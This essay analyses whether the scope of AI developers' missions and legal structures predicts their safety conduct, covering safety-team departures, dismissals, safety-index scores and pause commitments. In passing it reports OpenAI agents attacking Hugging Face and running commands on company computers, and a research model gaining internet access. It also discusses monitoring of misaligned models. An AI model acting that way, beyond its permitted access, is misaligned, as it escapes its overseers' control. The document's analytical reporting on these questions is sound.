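The board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) has limited extra freedom, because an ordinary board can usually defend caution as good for long-term value. The extra freedom matters most when refusing an offer, like Musk's for Twitter, would clearly make shareholders poorer. A PBC's board could refuse such an offer, as long as shareholders didn't replace the directors first.

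Both sides describe the same rule. It protects directors whether they delay or release a dangerous model, so the status alone is very weak evidence of which they will do. OpenAI's mission-only rule is better evidence because it removes one reason to release the model.

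## Hiring, retention and the standing of safety staff

OpenAI's mission-only rule binds its directors, but employees are usually the first to see that a model is dangerous. Who chose to work at the company partly determines how hard employees look for problems and whether anyone listens to them. A company with a clear mission can attract people who want that mission to succeed.

### Working for a cause

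*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models workers who care about what an organisation does as well as about money. In the model, an employer hires a worker for a project that is more likely to succeed if the worker puts in more effort. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for success. A worker who shares the mission also gets satisfaction from success, and the model measures that satisfaction in money.

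Suppose success is worth p to the employer and m to the worker apart from pay, and the employer pays a bonus of b for success. The worker's cost of effort is half the square of the chance of success, so the worker chooses a chance of success equal to b + m. If the worker has no better offer elsewhere, the employer's best bonus is (p − m)/2, or zero if the worker values success more than the employer does.

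Suppose that amounts are in millions of dollars and that success is worth $600,000 to the employer.

| Worker | Value of success to the worker | Best bonus | Chance of success | Employer's expected gain, before the fixed wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the mission | $300,000 | $150,000 | 45% | $202,500 |
| Prefers a different mission | $100,000 | $250,000 | 35% | $122,500 |
| Cares only about money | $0 | $300,000 | 30% | $90,000 |

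Workers who share their employer's mission work harder than those who don't, even for smaller bonuses. A well-matched employer and worker also create more value to share than a mismatched pair, so competition tends to bring them together.

Suppose the employer changes its mission to one the first worker likes less, so that success is worth only $100,000 to that worker. If the bonus stays at $150,000, the chance of success falls from 45% to 25%, lower than for the worker who cares only about money. Raising the bonus to $250,000 increases the chance to only 35%. Besley and Ghatak expect morale to recover once staff who dislike the new mission leave and people who like it replace them.

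This can make an employer reluctant to change its mission. If success under the new mission were worth $680,000, the employer would still gain less with its old staff ($152,100) than it did under the old mission. With new staff who share the new mission, it would gain $240,100. An employer that can replace people quickly therefore has much less reason to keep its old mission for the sake of its existing staff.

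Good workers may also refuse to join if they expect the mission to change later. Besley and Ghatak think this is one reason to have trustees who protect the mission, so Anthropic's trust may help with recruitment even if it never overrules anyone.

AI companies compete fiercely for staff, which raises pay for everyone, but the model still predicts that workers who share the mission will accept less. If rival offers forced the employer to pay a $600,000 bonus to someone who cared only about money, the worker who shared the mission would stay for $300,000. High salaries at a company are therefore weak evidence that its staff don't believe in the mission.

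### Who a mission attracts

A narrow mission limits who applies to a company. SSI has about 50 employees and a single task, so someone who wants to write labour policy or design a shopping assistant has little reason to apply.

A mission as broad as "benefit humanity" selects much less for shared goals than a single-issue mission does. An alignment researcher may think it means avoiding a catastrophe, an economist may think it means sharing wealth, and a product manager may think it means giving a billion people a useful tool. All three could accept lower pay for the sake of the mission and not discover that they disagree until a decision forces them to choose. This may partly explain why most of OpenAI's staff opposed the board in November 2023.

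A broad company also needs more kinds of staff. Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 within a year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, and had around 3,000 by May 2026, according to Palazzolo's organisation chart, *Anthropic*. A company that sells to consumers and governments, studies employment and plans to give away billions of dollars needs lawyers, economists and salespeople, and safety becomes one department among several. Some of this comes from size rather than breadth, since SSI would also need lawyers and salespeople if it started selling a model.

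### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never given the team its promised share.

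Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount promised would have become a smaller share of its computing over time, because it was based on what the company had in 2023. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, the same amount would be 2.5% of the total after three years. OpenAI also didn't say publicly how it would measure the share.

Other safety leaders and teams did not last long either.

| Team | Task | What happened |
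|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
| Preparedness | Testing models for catastrophic risks | Its first leader, Aleksander Mądry, moved to other work in July 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining and promoting the mission inside and outside the company | OpenAI created it in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026 |

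Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Brundage cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". That is one person's opinion, but it concerns how much power safety staff have in practice, which an organisation chart would not show.

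OpenAI continued to work on safety after it closed these teams, and it moved many of their members elsewhere in the company. There is a good argument for doing so, because a safety researcher who works beside the people building the product might change it, while a separate department can write papers that those people never read. But a researcher who reports to a product manager is in a weaker position to object to a launch date. Weeks after the Superalignment team closed, Altman announced that he would lead a new Safety and Security Committee, as Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. He left the committee later that year, which made it much more independent of management.

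Several who left found employers whose missions suited them better. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over its alignment research, followed in August. Sutskever started SSI. Besley and Ghatak's model predicts this kind of movement, and in the model it is an improvement because everyone ends up better matched. The public may not have gained, however, because OpenAI went on building frontier models with fewer of the people most likely to object to a dangerous one.

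### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had also asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to examine the attack independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

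The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October. The table combines the account in Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* with their social media posts.

| Employee | Reason the employee reports hearing | Employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
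| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting. She had asked for its removal, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave him the reason only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. The three also denied leaking information about a new model design that might be harder to monitor. They said the news article about it had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs.

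OpenAI, by contrast, said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the violations a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The article also quotes an internal memo from an unnamed research leader: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

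Outsiders can't determine who is right. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct, but the company has not disclosed the specific violations, possibly for legal reasons. METR declined to comment to NPR.

Both accounts could also be partly true. The letter says OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so someone acting in good faith could have shared something the company later decided was forbidden. Wang's account should be the easiest to check, since OpenAI's IT department presumably has a record of her request.

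In an earlier dispute of the same kind, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises his account that he had refused to sign the staff letter demanding the board's resignation and had written a critical internal memo. Aschenbrenner told Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI's stated reason was a leak, meaning a planning document he had shared with outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive. This account, too, gives only one side of the dispute.

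Even a justified dismissal can discourage other staff if nobody explains which rule the person broke. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The research leader wrote in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, so publishing such rules would be an easy way to show it.

A narrower mission would probably not have protected the three. They appealed to OpenAI's mission throughout their letter, and the company did not say they had misunderstood it. A single-issue developer can be at least as strict about confidentiality. SSI publishes almost nothing, and a researcher there who spoke freely to outside evaluators might well lose their job sooner.

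### Counting safety staff

The share of employees who work on safety may be a simpler guide to their standing. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) gives a rough estimate. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarizes her figures as about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had around 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

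Other counts are much lower. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 30 full-time safety researchers at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, less than a tenth of Olson's figure for the same company. A year of hiring may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from what each count includes. The lower count covers technical research and leaves out people who work on safety only some of the time. Mentat notes that the higher count comes with no definition of safety work. No reliable count exists for any of these companies, so comparing them would be little better than guessing.

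Even if all 170 people worked at Anthropic, they would be less than 6% of its staff. Safety specialists are therefore probably a small minority even at the frontier company best known for employing them.

Public figures on retention cover whole companies, and there are no comparable figures for safety teams. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is too small to credit to its mission, and its rapidly rising share price gave people another reason to stay.

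Headcounts of safety staff also leave out employees who care about safety but have other jobs. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026). Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that such support from current employees was new.

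Over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July asking for slower development of the most advanced systems. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394, far more than any count of its safety staff. But signing in large numbers doesn't give employees control of policy. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October share filing to mean that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

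### Whether to join

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to work for the companies that build it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He explained his decision in unusual detail, including the case against it.

Carlsmith thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology these companies are building will destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose that risk. He joined Anthropic anyway because a frontier company can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as studying the newest models, showing the public evidence of danger and setting good examples for the industry. He tentatively thought that the world would be worse off without Anthropic. He also thought that a particular person's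 work there could do good even if the company did more harm than good overall.

Carlsmith took several objections seriously. Most of the danger may come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case writing better instructions for Claude would do little to reduce it. Anthropic may also already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, which could lead them to think alike and make them less willing to criticise the company. He accepted that he was adding to this problem. He and Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI in his own name, but he needs the company's approval to write about his work there.

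Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, argued in late 2025 that safety-minded employees should trust Anthropic much less. He wrote that Dario Amodei had led early investors to believe that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said pushed that frontier. Some employees replied that holding back had once been the company's strategy but never a commitment. Samin thought that even an honest misunderstanding was serious when a company was raising large sums to build something so dangerous.

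Samin also pointed out that Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would act as though alignment might be extremely hard until it had good evidence otherwise. He found no public explanation of what evidence would make the company call for a halt. He asked employees to write down in advance what would make them leave.

His advice is sensible whether or not his criticisms are fair. Staff can restrain an employer only if they notice that the mission has changed and are willing to leave. In Besley and Ghatak's example, the worker's satisfaction falls as soon as the mission changes. But at a real company the change may take five years, with a reasonable explanation at every step, and by then many of the people who would have objected at the start may have left or got used to it.

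The main disagreement is about what Anthropic would do when safety became very expensive. Carlsmith was himself wary of any plan that relied on the company taking steps that would cripple its business. Anthropic lost a great deal of business a few months later when it refused the Pentagon's terms. This is some evidence in its favour, but the refusal did not require it to stop building a more powerful model.

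#### Shares and friends

One critic questioned Carlsmith's decision to accept Anthropic shares for the time being, because someone who helps judge whether a model is safe to release could lose a lot of money by deciding that it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. But he wanted the money partly to give away and partly for himself, for reasons that included security, family and the freedom to choose later work.

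An Anthropic employee who held shares said their value had almost no effect on his or her decisions. Another commenter replied that people often don't notice what influences them, which is hard to dispute.

Employees who plan to give the money away still face the conflict, and Anthropic's matching scheme could strengthen it. According to an employee, the company added three dollars for every dollar of shares that early staff gave, on up to half of their holdings. Suppose an early employee has shares worth $10 million and pledges half, so that charities would receive $20 million with the match. If delaying a model halved the share price, the employee would lose $2.5 million on the shares they kept and the charities would lose $10 million, and a generous person might find the charities' loss harder to accept.

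Friends and colleagues may affect judgement even more than money does. An employee can sell their shares, but disagreeing every day with people they like and admire is hard. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who held other views, and it helped that he had published his own views before he joined.

### Thinking alike, or working at the margin

Besley and Ghatak accept that agreement between employer and staff can make an organisation resist change. Their model assumes that people who work hard for the mission know how to achieve it, so it leaves out the risk that everyone is wrong in the same way. If all the researchers at a company with a single safety goal believe in the same method, they may all fail to look for the flaw that would ruin it.

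If five people review a model, each has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about one time in 400. But if one fault in five lies in an area that none of them thinks to examine, they will miss at least 20% of faults, and hiring 50 more people with the same training would not help.

A broad company is likely to employ people with more varied assumptions, though its lawyers and economists won't find many faults in a model's training. Its greater problem is that its safety team may find a fault but be unable to get anyone to act on it. A single-issue company could have this problem too, if its capabilities staff have more influence than its safety staff.

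Uniform thinking may look like the smaller of the two dangers only because there is less evidence about it. OpenAI is known to have broken a promise of computing power and closed several teams, but hardly anyone outside SSI knows how its staff make decisions.

Similar thinking among staff is probably easier to correct than neglect of the safety team, because a company can invite outsiders with different views to examine its work. Outsiders can also point out that a company is ignoring its safety team, but they can't make it listen. To make the company listen, the team needs a guaranteed budget and someone with the power to stop a release, a power OpenAI's safety committee now has. Outside reviewers also need somebody inside the company who is free to answer their questions, which was Korbak's job during METR's investigation.

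## Whether mission scope predicts conduct

A company with either a narrow or a broad mission can guarantee its safety team a budget or underfund it. To show that mission scope affects conduct, one would have to find choices that a company would have made differently under a broader or narrower mission.

Most safety work can't show that a company's mission shaped its conduct, because the work has other benefits. Publishing alignment research helps a developer recruit scientists and reassure customers, so a company might do it under almost any mission. A choice is better evidence if the company gave up money, time or its lead over rivals to make it. The evidence is stronger still if outsiders could have predicted the choice from the mission, which is hard when the mission is broad. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* points out that wide agreement on serving the public interest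 hides disagreement about what this requires.

The best evidence would come from a developer that changed its mission while its rivals kept theirs. OpenAI and xAI come closest. xAI gave up its legal purpose in May 2024, and OpenAI dropped safety from the mission in its tax return in November 2025. But OpenAI had restructured a month earlier, and xAI has since merged with two other companies, so any later change in conduct would be hard to attribute to the change in mission.

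### Different structures, similar conduct

Lévesque studied legal structure instead of scope. Her November 2026 report for the independent AI Now Institute compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies have done. The three make similar promises under different structures, so their conduct should differ if structure has a strong effect. She concludes that they all "ultimately move to the beat of the market".

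She attributes this to the high cost of frontier AI, which forces developers to keep raising money. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of about $3.7 billion. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In *Coming Soon*, Lévesque (2026) expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, though they also give activist shareholders and securities law more influence.

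This explanation fits Google DeepMind least well. Its parent, Alphabet, is one of the world's most profitable companies and can pay for the next model without new investors. If Google DeepMind behaves like the other companies, competition may matter more than the need to raise money.

Lévesque claims that the companies resolve "any tensions" in favour of financial interest. This is probably too strong, since Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms looks like an exception. A weaker claim, that an unusual structure rarely prevents a company from following its financial interest, would be consistent with this example.

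### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares more companies. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents and a survey of the companies. The experts graded the areas they knew and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

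The table shows the seven developers that also appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025).

| Developer | Legal form in mid-2026 | Score in 2025 | Score in 2026 | Governance grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.64 | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | 1.76 | 2.01 | C- |
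| Meta | Ordinary corporation | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | For-profit company | 0.62 | 0.88 | F |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |

The two PBCs, which have a public purpose in law, have the highest scores, but they earn part of their governance grade for that structure, so counting it as evidence that structure improves conduct would be circular. The letter grades in the other five areas average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind. OpenAI, which is controlled by a nonprofit, therefore scores barely higher than Google DeepMind, which is part of an ordinary corporation. Google DeepMind and Meta both have an ordinary corporate structure, yet their overall scores differ by 0.69, slightly more than the 0.65 difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

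The governance grade is also less informative about missions than its name suggests, because only one of its four indicators covers a company's structure and mandate. The other three cover whistleblowing, including whether the company publishes its policy and how it has treated staff who raised concerns. These are important, but a company could adopt an excellent whistleblowing policy under any mission.

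Changes over time don't show a simple link between mission and conduct either. OpenAI's score rose over the year in which it dropped safety from the mission stated in its tax return. xAI's score fell by almost half, but the company had given up its legal purpose more than a year before the first of the two scores. The panel and some of the indicators changed between editions, so small differences in score mean little.

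In an interview for *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the top three might lead for other reasons: they are American, they are the richest, and they have worked on AI the longest. He declined to guess which of these mattered.

The grades also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. The institute accepts that it often can't distinguish bad practice from poor disclosure, and it can't verify what companies report. It also campaigns on AI risk. One of its indicators records whether a company answered its survey. Another records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now, though a careful company could disagree with that call.

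### A low risk for the wrong reason

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, and its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

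The absence of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence that a mission, broad or narrow, has made a company safe, because a careless developer with equally limited models might have posed a similarly low risk. A harder test of these missions will come when models are capable enough that safety depends on safeguards.

The review is better evidence about Anthropic's openness, because the company let an outsider see unpublished material and then criticise it in public. In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed another part of an Anthropic risk report, which covered the danger of models automating AI research. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. Accepting this kind of criticism does some harm to a company's reputation.

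But companies with quite different histories and structures, not only Anthropic, have agreed to let outside evaluators in, though they may not give them equally good access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and that Altman committed OpenAI to the same step.

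### Promises to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if its models crossed certain thresholds, whatever its competitors did. Under version 3.0, from early 2026, it will consider pausing only if they pause too, as Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the Index, told Krishan.

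Anthropic's purpose didn't change when the policy did, so the wording of that purpose can't explain why the company gave up the promise at that point. The company could defend either version of the policy under the same wording. A responsible developer might stop when it can't make a model safe, or it might carry on because it expects less careful rivals to take its place.

Suppose Anthropic thinks that its next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that if it pauses, a careless rival will get there first with a model that has a 3% chance. A mission to produce the best outcome for humanity favours carrying on. A narrower mission to "ensure that superintelligence is safe" also favours carrying on, because the rival's model would be more dangerous. A rule against building anything with a 1% chance of catastrophe requires Anthropic to stop. In this case, the decision depends on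 whether the mission concerns the state of the world or the company's own conduct, and both broad and single-issue missions can be written either way.

The weakness in this reasoning is that every developer can think it is the careful one, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. In 2018 OpenAI promised to respond to a dangerous race by helping a careful rival, but its updated Preparedness Framework lets it relax its own requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. OpenAI's leaders can also override its internal Safety Advisory Group.

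OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone is compatible with both responses. Meta, an ordinary corporation, moved in the same direction as the two PBCs, so the retreat probably had a common cause, most likely competition. New laws may have contributed, since companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, while promising less about pausing.

### OpenAI's training pauses

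OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models learn from rewards. It also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

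Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company claiming it can stop should name who decides, when the arrangement began and what outsiders can measure, and should have used or tested that ability. OpenAI gave dates and a measurable time limit, and it had stopped, which is much stronger evidence than a promise in a policy document.

The pauses are weak evidence about OpenAI's mission. Its current wording doesn't mention safety, so nobody could have predicted the pauses from it. OpenAI's duty to consider only the mission on safety questions may have made the pauses easier to approve. But OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face and run commands on the company's own research computers, and almost any company would want to regain control of its systems after that. Halting the most valuable work for eleven days is costly, but a lawsuit or a stolen model could easily cost more.

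A pause before anything had gone wrong would be a better test. If a single-issue developer paused development because its safety research had fallen behind, while its rivals continued and nobody outside the company knew of any problem, fear of publicity or lawsuits would be a much less plausible explanation.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of uses it would not pursue. The list included weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the Google executive James Manyika defended the new approach partly by arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

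The mission "to benefit humanity" can support either keeping or removing Google's old weapons pledge, depending on whether one thinks democracies will use the weapons well. A mission limited to alignment would have given Google even less reason to make the pledge. The removal is therefore some evidence for the value of a specific promise. Employees and journalists could compare a contract with the list of uses Google had ruled out, but after Google removed the list, they had only a general commitment to act responsibly.

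The Future of Life Institute found that Google's competitors Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link between Claude and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed about 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that such a use wouldn't have violated Anthropic's limits because a person made the final decision. His answer is consistent with the two limits Anthropic defended against the Pentagon, and it shows how many military uses they allow. Nong told Krishan that even a fatal mistake by Claude might not breach them.

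### Whether only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier

The most pessimistic explanation for these retreats is that only companies that maximise profit could survive at the frontier. Training the best models takes computing power that only large technology companies and very rich investors can afford. They want a return, so they have reason to avoid a developer that might withhold a finished model for the public's sake. Such a developer would raise less money and fall behind. Even sincere founders could therefore retreat from their mission if they concluded that they had to stay at the frontier to do any good.

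If this is right, the scope of a company's mission has little effect on its conduct. A company whose only aim was safety and one with ten public causes would both have to choose between following commercial incentives and leaving the competition.

Two publications support this view. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, applies the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's idea of "amoral drift" to OpenAI. They predicted that market pressure and weak legal protection would slowly end companies' social missions. The article also asks whether AI companies addressed the wrong problem when they weakened shareholders, since a powerful supplier and an irreplaceable staff got Altman reinstated at OpenAI in 2023. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* similarly treats cloud computing as a way for Amazon, Microsoft and Google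 to control companies they don't fully own. Special classes of shares don't protect a developer from a supplier that can cut off its computing.

The sums also keep growing. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the eleven months to August 2026, Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing, much of it under multi-year commitments. A company with commitments this large can't easily stop selling.

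However, the argument shows only that a developer needs enough money to stay at the frontier, which can be less than the most it could raise. Suppose staying there costs $50 billion a year, and a developer could raise $70 billion a year by pursuing profit at every opportunity. It could then give up as much as $20 billion for safety or other causes and keep its place. If competition pushed the cost to $70 billion, it would have nothing to spare. The argument therefore gets stronger as the race gets more expensive, but a mission can still have some influence while the cost is below what the developer could raise.

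Some companies have used that room. Anthropic stayed at the frontier after refusing the Pentagon's terms, and Google kept its weapons pledge for almost seven years. Investors have also been more tolerant than the argument implies. They put billions of dollars into SSI when it had nothing to sell, and bought shares in Anthropic that gave them very little control.

Defenders of the argument can reply that Anthropic's refusal attracted staff and customers, and so may have paid for itself. That is possible, but if every apparent sacrifice counts as disguised profit-seeking, no conduct could refute the argument, and it is no longer a prediction.

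Foundation-controlled companies such as Novo Nordisk and Bosch, which The Elysian lists alongside the Guardian, are another possible counterexample. They have long competed without answering mainly to ordinary investors. But their purposes rarely require them to withhold their best products, as safety might require an AI developer to do.

The argument is most convincing for sacrifices so large that a developer would lose its place at the frontier. The choices described here were all much smaller. They show that companies sometimes give up money or time, but not how any of them would choose between its mission and staying a leading developer.

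### Why the comparison is weak

Even perfect measurements of these companies' conduct would not settle whether scope matters, because there are too few companies. Suppose researchers ranked SSI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI by how safely they behaved, and SSI came first. If missions had no effect and every order were equally likely, SSI would still come first one time in five. With three single-issue developers and three broad ones, the single-issue group would take the top three places by chance only one time in 20, but no single-issue developer is at the frontier yet.

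Companies with different missions also have different founders. Sutskever chose a narrow mission because he already cared about safety and wanted to work on little else. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and wanted to build a company with a stronger emphasis on safety. If either company behaves carefully, its founders' beliefs might explain both the conduct and the mission. A company that kept its mission after its founders left would help separate the two influences. Anthropic may eventually provide such a case, since it has arrangements for the end of its founders' voting control.

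The lack of single-issue developers to judge is at least as serious a problem. The Index selects companies mainly for the models they have released, so it leaves out SSI. If the experts graded SSI, they would find no published safety framework, whistleblowing policy or test results, and would probably fail it in most areas. Yet SSI has no users for its models to harm. A low grade would accurately reflect how little SSI discloses, but the company might still work very carefully.

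SSI's one known costly choice was apparently to turn down Meta's offer, which is evidence that it is committed to staying independent. Nobody outside SSI has seen it choose between releasing a profitable model and making that model safer. LawZero hasn't faced that choice, and may never face it if it only builds guardrails for other companies' systems.

Repeating METR's pilot could improve the evidence without waiting for more companies to appear. METR assessed four developers over the same four weeks, including their internal use of AI agents, which public documents describe poorly. Further rounds would show whether a company's conduct changes when its mission, owner or founder does. SSI could take part before it released anything, since the assessment concerns how a company uses AI internally.
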